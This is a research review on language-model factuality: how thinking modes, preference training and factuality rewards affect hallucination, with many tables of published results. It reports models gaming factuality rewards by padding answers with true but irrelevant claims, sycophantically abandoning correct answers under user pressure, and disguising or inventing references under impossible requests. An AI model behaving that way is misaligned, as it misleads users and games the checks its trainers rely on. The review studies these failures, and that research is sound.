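Turning thinking on can help even if more thinking does not. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of thinking in 14 models. They tested the models on SimpleQA, the parametric part of FACTS, and FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. The models had no search tools, and most prompts included an instruction to answer only if sure.

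Accuracy stayed mostly flat as reasoning increased. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smaller budget cut their reasoning short, but they gained nothing more at 2,048. These results don't rule out a benefit from switching thinking on, and Zhao and colleagues note that thinking can still be more accurate than answering directly.

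Wrong answers often became more common. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Most of the increase came from models attempting more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's errors fell by 4.4 points, but in 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model had abstained rather than answered correctly.

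Zhao and colleagues suggest that long traces also create false confidence. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then mentioned checking a CV it had no access to, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through longer traces, compared with 46% for shorter ones. These are relative positions, so the model did not necessarily settle on the wrong answer sooner. If the high-effort traces were eight times as long, the wrong answer appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace.

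They add a theoretical limit. Without outside information, reasoning can only process what the trained model contains. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model contains an amount of information I about the right one, then

chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

When the model has no information about a birthday, m is 365 and the lower bound on the failure rate is about 88%. The bound is loose, since the true failure rate would be 99.7%, but no amount of reasoning can bring the rate below it. The bound does not rule out gains from reasoning when the model has stored the answer, which WikiProfile suggests is common for Wikipedia facts.

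Changing the prompt can also affect how well a model uses its reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reason by default. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by 0.8 points on average, and four of the eight gains were statistically significant. For gpt-oss-20b, the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points. On mathematics problems, the same instruction lowered the scores of three of the four models. Ma and Hewitt argue that this is because developers have trained these models to reason well about mathematics but not about recalling facts.

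They also forced three of the models to produce an empty reasoning trace, which lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 6.9 points on average. gpt-oss-20b lost 14.9 points on TriviaQA, far more than the 4.2-point difference for Qwen3-8B. Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since the experiment did not use a built-in switch.

### Impossible requests and simulated worlds

Thinking can make a model follow instructions more closely, which may conflict with accuracy. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on 25 computer science topics. Most well-known papers in these areas appeared at conferences, and the prompt did not allow the models to leave any field blank. Each model produced 250 references with thinking and 250 with it off or, for Gemini, at its minimal setting. Student annotators looked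 up the papers. The last row of this table is the remainder after subtracting the three kinds of error:

| Reference | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
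| No such error | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

In one altered reference, a model attributed a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers. Niimi concludes that thinking replaces open violations of the request with distortions that are harder to detect. Both models produced more altered and invented references with thinking, but the rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

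With thinking, both models also found many more references that met the request. Among the references presented as journal articles, the share that was altered or invented fell from 51% to 25% for GPT-5.2 and from 38% to 34% for Gemini. Thinking therefore helps a user who wants only journal articles but slightly hurts one who wants real papers of any kind. The number of completely accurate references of any kind rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

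In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated worlds where a program keeps track of what is true. The worlds are grids of rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of work in a computer terminal. Because the prompt describes what the model can observe, most questions test grounding and inference rather than memory for facts.

In the grids, thinking made two Claude models better at reporting what was visible but worse at predicting the effects of fires, floods and pressure plates. The error rate on these causal questions rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting future states gives a reasoning model more opportunities to invent intermediate steps.

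Results from the other two worlds do not support that as a general rule. Chess questions also ask about the results of future moves, but thinking cut GPT-5.4-mini's causal errors on chess from 52% to 13%. Causal errors also fell slightly for the two Claude models. In the terminal tests, Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% with thinking off to 86.2% at the maximum setting. Some of the harder grid levels include notice boards that contradict what the model can observe, and a model may give these false notices more weight when its trace is longer. Token limits complicate the comparisons. Models usually had 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking, so a model with thinking off had little room to work out a chess position.

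*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Thinking also did not help these models reject implausible evidence. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Thinking helps most with facts that a model has encoded but has difficulty recalling. In WikiProfile, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most-visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that already recalls most popular facts has less room to improve.

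Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more on SimpleQA Verified questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple questions. However, the labelled questions were a small group, about 10% of the total, and the estimates were imprecise.

Whether more reasoning helps or hurts can depend on whether the model has access to evidence. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions about hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

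Turning reasoning on carries the greatest risk in tasks where the best response is to abstain. Zhao and colleagues observed extra guesses in this situation. HalluWorld's terminal tests also include questions that cannot be answered from the available record. GPT-5.5 did worse on these at three of four thinking settings than with thinking off, even though its overall accuracy rose from 86.4% to about 95%.

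These features describe averages and do not reliably predict whether thinking will help on a particular question. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from the question alone whether Qwen3 should think. Across six factual datasets, Qwen3-8B averaged 26.6% accuracy when the classifier chose, compared with 25.7% when it never thought and 27.6% when it always thought. Whether thinking helps may depend partly on what the model happens to write in its trace, which does not yet exist when the classifier makes its choice.

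## What preference training does to factual consistency

Preference training, unlike switching thinking on or off, changes a model's weights. The people whose choices guide it may prefer an answer because it is true, detailed or polite, or because it agrees with them. If nobody rewards accuracy separately, its effect on factual consistency depends on which of these qualities the preferences reflect. Most controlled experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Newer measurements cover one effect, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

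### Two studies with opposite results

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop occurred during fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any comparisons between preferred and rejected answers.

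The 25% drop on TruthfulQA is almost certainly relative. The same summary gives a 31% improvement in recognizing unethical actions, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%, a drop of 17.5 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. If the 25% is also relative, a model that started at 32% on TruthfulQA would end at 24%, about what random guessing among four or five options would give. Grading was also difficult because the models had to repeat the correct option. One sample answer gives the number of the right option followed by the text of a wrong one.

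Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, reported that RLHF reduced hallucination. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models with PPO and tested them on 1,000 questions from five fields. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each answer and judged them. These are the shares of answers with at least one false statement, before and after training:

| Field | Alpaca | Vicuna |
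|---|---|---|
| Open domain | 65.3% → 55.3% | 64.5% → 53.8% |
| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 70.8% → 68.3% |
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 72.6% → 70.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 49.5% → 48.5% |

The answers also became more concise, and an answer with fewer statements has fewer chances to contain a false one. The share of false statements fell by less, from 29.0% to 25.0% for Alpaca on open-domain questions and from 30.3% to 25.8% for Vicuna.

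The training data explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Li, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in a model's answer and rewrite the answer until it found none. Their reward model learned to prefer the corrected version. They call the method RLHF, but it rewards factual accuracy directly. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju instead used general preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

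The starting models also differed. Alpaca and Vicuna had already been through fine-tuning, the stage that caused most of the fall in the other study, so a test of the later stage alone could not detect that loss. The tests also reward different behavior, since a model can avoid false statements by writing less in a free answer but not on a multiple-choice question. Because GPT-4 both corrected the training answers and graded the results, a model that learned GPT-4's mistakes would not lose points for them. Li, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched human labels more than 91% of the time in every field, but they checked this on answers from ChatGPT.

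### Longer answers and unfamiliar facts

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, compared general and factual preferences in one model. They began with a pilot in which accuracy was the only goal, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write biographies. As better examples to learn from, they used biographies that the same model had written with the help of retrieved documents. The trained models then had to write about 183 other people without documents:

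| Training | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents at test time | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the document-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, document-based biographies preferred over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

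Training on more accurate texts made the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the documents supplying facts the model had never learned. Without the documents, the model could imitate the amount of detail but lacked the knowledge behind it. The gap is only 2.2 points between the two fine-tuned models but 18 between the two DPO models.

They then studied ordinary training for general requests, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 requests with human-written answers, then applied DPO with the model itself rating how well its answers followed instructions. The tests were biographies, 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval (a set of user instructions) and the 141 FAVA prompts. Each cell gives the FActScore, followed by the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer:

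| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | FLAME fine-tuning, ordinary DPO | FLAME fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) |
| AlpacaEval facts | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 43.9 (21.6 / 28.8) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) |
| FAVA | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 55.0 (25.4 / 22.0) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) |

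Ordinary DPO made the biographies 22% longer, adding 8.2 unsupported claims per biography but only 3.5 supported ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favors long, detailed answers and so encourages claims beyond the model's knowledge. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the DPO-trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the version without DPO gave a relatively short answer.

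The other two datasets do not show the same loss. Unsupported claims increased on both, but supported claims increased by more. Precision improved on the AlpacaEval requests. On FAVA, precision fell by 1.5 points when averaged over answers, as in FActScore, but rose from 45% to 51% when all claims were pooled. Rewarding detail therefore did the most harm on biographies, where many of the added details were beyond the model's knowledge.

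FLAME changes both stages of training:

1. The fine-tuned model classifies each request as factual or not.
2. For factual requests, the original model writes ten answers after seeing five examples. These replace the human answer in fine-tuning, which avoids teaching facts that the model does not know. Other requests keep their human answers.
3. DPO uses the ordinary pairs plus extra pairs for factual requests, in which the preferred answer has a larger share of supported claims.

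On biographies, the full method scored 5.6 points higher than ordinary training. Changing the fine-tuning answers, without any reward for accuracy, accounted for 4.0 of those points. On the other two datasets, the factual preference pairs contributed more than the new fine-tuning answers did. The full method did not make the model less helpful, since GPT-4 preferred its answers to the ordinary model's in 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

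FLAME did not recover all the precision lost in training. The original model scored 53.1 on biographies when given five examples in the prompt, though it made only 15.3 supported claims per answer, compared with 25.9 for FLAME.

The study also shows that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Lin and colleagues scored free-form answers to TruthfulQA with two measures of word overlap. Ordinary DPO lowered the BLEU-based score from 0.37 to 0.03 but raised the ROUGE-based score from 0.20 to 0.54. They suggest that the longer answers caused the difference.

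Researchers still treat the mismatch between preferences and accuracy as a problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that uses true-or-false labels to correct it.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the unfamiliar-facts explanation on short questions. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and asked it each question 170 times under different prompts and sampling settings. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size but with different kinds of facts. They stopped some runs when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and continued others to 50 passes, when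 the model had learned every example:

| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test questions, early stop → 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Well known (most probable answer always right) | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Partly known (most probable answer sometimes right) | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

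After 50 training passes over facts that were new to the model, it failed on nearly half of the facts that it had originally answered reliably. Training on facts that it answered correctly only some of the time worked better than training on facts that it answered reliably, apparently because this taught the model to retrieve facts it had learned less firmly.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A simple formula fitted its test accuracy over the course of training:

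accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the whole dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. For example, learning unknown locations could make answers about who founded a company less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues conclude that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to produce the names from that fact in unrelated contexts.

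Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the later decline in accuracy on attempted questions. With early stopping, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, while a model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong.

These results may not explain the fall on TruthfulQA. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by then. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju made only three passes through their data. The datasets differ too much to compare the number of passes directly, but the harm from unknown facts depends on the model learning them. The experiment on unknown facts also covers only one model and short answers.

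### Confidence before and after training

Preference training rewards a model for producing the preferred answer, not for matching each answer's probability to its chance of being right, so it can concentrate probability on fewer answers. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. Llama-7B's perplexity on its own text fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after fine-tuning and to 5.72 after PPO. The prompts came from a toxicity test, so this is indirect evidence about factual answers. But if the same narrowing affects them, repeated answers will agree more often whether or not they are true, and detectors that rely on disagreement will miss more errors.

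### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some changes are improvements, so *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong answer after the user supplies evidence.

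Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, because people and reward models often prefer well-written answers that agree with the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. They asked mathematics and medical questions, then challenged the answers in four increasingly forceful ways, from simple disagreement to a citation. These are the rates at which the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one:

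| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two models and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. It had a larger effect on opinions, making Tülu 3 agree with the user 7.2 points more often, though SmolLM3 did not change.

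Preference data could still contribute to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three model families the preferred answers activated it more strongly than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so the small models could have learned sycophancy from those examples.

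In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) also found that yielding usually begins before these stages. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, mostly on moral judgments. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding to an opposing opinion rose sharply when instruction data was added late in pretraining. Later training raised or lowered the overall amount of yielding, depending on the model. It also largely determined which questions the final model yielded on.

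The newest rates are much lower for well-known facts. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off. After the model's first answer, the user argued for a wrong answer over three turns. The model ended up accepting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts, 6.4% of those about logic puzzles where one clue refuted it, and 29.7% of those about puzzles where refuting it took several clues.

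Most concessions on hard puzzles came from models that could not reliably solve them. Models accepted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could. When two of the models were retested at maximum reasoning effort, their concession rates on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Plain repetition was at least as effective at winning concessions as emotional appeals or fallacious arguments.

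The drop from 46% to 1.3% does not measure progress, because the 2023 test counted every changed answer and used different tasks. The 1.3% also covers only 62 well-known facts, so the rate for obscure ones could be much higher. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that an opposing opinion changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often when the model was divided between two answers than when it was certain. They measured this on moral questions, but a model may be similarly divided about a date it only half remembers.

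Huang and Zhang also repeated each conversation without the user's challenge, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. On arithmetic problems, challenges tended to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more accurate and Claude Haiku 4.5 less accurate. Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing view it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the answers changed would make both models look sycophantic.

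## Training experiments that reward factual accuracy

General preferences do not reliably reward accuracy, so researchers have included factuality scores in the reward. A model can then raise its reward by becoming more accurate, but also by exploiting weaknesses in the scorer.

### Preferences ranked by a factuality score

The early methods scored a fixed set of answers before training began. In 2023, Tian and colleagues ranked a model's own answers by FActScore to create pairs for DPO, an approach that FLAME later extended. FactAlign (2024) instead labels each answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average and bad otherwise. Another term in its training objective applies labels to individual sentences.

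Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FactAlign in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from. The version they retrained scored 2.6 points lower than its baseline, whereas the published gain was 24.8 points. They had left out FactAlign's general-purpose prompts, and the original experiments also showed no gain without them.

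A fixed set of answers also goes out of date, because the model's answers resemble it less as training proceeds. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers at every step, so it requires a much faster scorer.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues made VeriScore fast enough for online training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer to under five seconds. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, their reward is

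reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, "win" is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

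With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, four invented answers would earn these rewards:

| Answer | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 39 claims supported, judge prefers it | 0.750 | 0.034 | 0.1 | 0.884 |
| 5 of 5 supported, judge rejects it | 0.833 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.851 |
| 1 of 1 supported, judge rejects it | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.507 |
| 60 of 65 supported but mostly off topic, judge rejects it | 0.909 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.950 |

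The added 1 also discourages very short answers, since a single true claim earns only 0.5 from the first term. A weakness, shown in the last row, is that a long, accurate answer to a different question can still earn the most, because a win adds only as much as 10 points of precision.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic prompts. They used 3,000 to fine-tune the model on its own most precise answers, each with a reasoning trace, and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. Averaged over six datasets, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. The main version of the reward set λ to zero, so only the added 1 in the first term encouraged detail.

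Most of the gain in precision did not require online training. Fine-tuning alone raised precision to 55.9%, though it cut the number of supported claims to 17.5, and adding DPO raised precision to 67.8%. But the DPO model's win rate was only 37.8%, so the online version's main advantage was the quality of its answers. The source of that advantage is unclear because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, while the online reward also included relevance.

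### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Chen and colleagues demonstrated it by changing the weights of the three terms:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
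| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores and the worst win rate. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term restored the win rate but lowered precision by several points, and the problem returned when detail had more weight.

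The win rate averaged 54.4% but also varied between datasets. On the hard part of FACTORY, the main version's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, compared with 22.3% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but its win rate was only 47.1%, the lowest of the six datasets. Reinforcement learning on 4,000 unrelated prompts is unlikely to have taught an 8-billion-parameter model many obscure facts. The model may have replaced specific claims with safer general ones, which would raise precision without making the answers more useful. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

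Amatya and colleagues reran the method and tested for irrelevant claims. The reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, and 36% of biographies contained at least one. But every trained model that wrote long answers included such claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so their presence alone does not show that this reward caused them.

Other rewards encourage different shortcuts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained to stay faithful to a document learn to copy from it, and that common defenses only replace this exploit with another. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an answer credit only if the reference material supports every claim. Like the pass rule in FACTS Grounding, this requirement favors short answers, which may be why the reward also includes a penalty based on information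 density.

Repeated claims can also distort a reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims that repeat each other and scores one claim from each group. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a checklist of the information that a good answer to each question should contain. Omissions then lower the reward, but the result depends on the quality of the checklist.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

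A reward based on the final answer treats a lucky guess like sound reasoning. Li and Ng designed FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) to reward the individual sentences of a reasoning trace as well. Each factual training question comes with relevant Wikipedia passages. An entailment model gives each sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward is

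reward = answer score + average sentence score

where the answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer after four sentences scored 1, 1, 0 and −1 therefore earns 1.25. A wrong answer whose sentences are all supported earns 1.

In ordinary GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. FSPO reverses the sign of that advantage for tokens in contradicted sentences when the answer's advantage is positive, and for tokens in supported sentences when it is negative. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, the tokens of a contradicted sentence in its reasoning get −1.73, so training discourages that sentence while encouraging the rest.

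Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several facts and 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
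| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large, but they do not all come from checking the reasoning, since the training also rewarded right answers and included mathematics. All three models started below the roughly 50% that random choices would score on HaluEval. They may often have failed to answer in a form the grader could use, in which case part of the improvement came from learning the format.

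A comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same data is more informative. For the Qwen base model, FSPO did better on HaluEval and MATH-500 than either GRPO with answer rewards alone or GRPO with sentence scores in the reward but no sign reversal. FSPO's outputs were about as long as ordinary GRPO's but had higher factuality scores, so the model did not raise its score by adding more true sentences. However, the entailment model was HHEM-2.1, the detector that did poorly on FaithBench. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions produced worse HaluEval results than training on 2,000.

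### Using direct answers as a baseline

FSPO needs evidence for every training question. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead use the model's own direct answers in a method called MARGO (mixed-mode advantage regularization for grounded optimization). They designed it to discourage thinking from turning right answers wrong, a problem they had measured earlier. Ordinary GRPO compares thinking answers only with each other, so the model learns nothing from a question if all of those answers are wrong, even if it could have answered correctly without thinking.

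MARGO samples six answers with thinking on and two direct answers with thinking off, and puts all eight in one group. Suppose the six thinking answers are wrong and the two direct answers are right. With rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the group mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each thinking answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and each direct answer gets +1.73, so training discourages the reasoning that led to the error.

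In general, before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a thinking answer with reward r is

(r − thinking average) + ¼ × (thinking average − direct average)

The fraction is the share of direct answers in the group. The second part raises the advantage of thinking answers on questions where thinking helps and lowers it where thinking hurts.

These are the average accuracies over six sets of factual questions:

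| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no training | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Thinking on, no training | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Thinking on, ordinary GRPO | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

All the trained models used the same questions, so the mixed groups probably explain MARGO's advantage over ordinary GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, MARGO also reduced harmful flips on three datasets, while ordinary GRPO had almost no effect. MARGO's gain also depended on the choice of questions. When Qwen3-4B was trained with MARGO on random TriviaQA questions instead of those on which the two modes clearly differed, it averaged 22.9%, almost the same as with no training.

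Qwen3-8B's gain on SimpleQA Verified, one of the largest, is doubtful. The model gained about 44 right answers on that benchmark's 1,000 questions but only 34 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, from which Google had selected the 1,000. Chance differences between runs or changes to the reference answers probably explain part of the gain on SimpleQA Verified. The model may also have gained some right answers by declining fewer questions, because the reward penalizes abstention.

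### Training on recall questions

Ma and Hewitt tested whether rewarding correct recall would make a model better at reasoning about facts. They trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, with a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference, 0.5 for one that contained it and 0 for anything else. An answer in the wrong format lost 0.1. The reward did not depend on the reasoning trace's content.

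Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that came from the model learning to give only the answer. Ma and Hewitt therefore also had GPT-5-mini extract the answer from each response before comparing it with the reference. On that measure, the gains were smaller and shrank further on other datasets:

| Dataset | Before | Fine-tuned on its own correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
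|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. One would expect this if training improves access to stored facts but adds few new ones, since a small model has probably not learned most of SimpleQA's obscure answers.

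The reasoning did not clearly improve. The traces grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. Where the trained model corrected an earlier mistake, it often stated the right answer sooner instead of working through more steps. Ma and Hewitt's results show that rewarding correct answers improves recall, but not that it does so by teaching better reasoning. Their reward is also zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so it creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

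### Rewards for abstention

A three-way reward removes much of that incentive. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for abstentions as well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other datasets, with and without retrieved documents:

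| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

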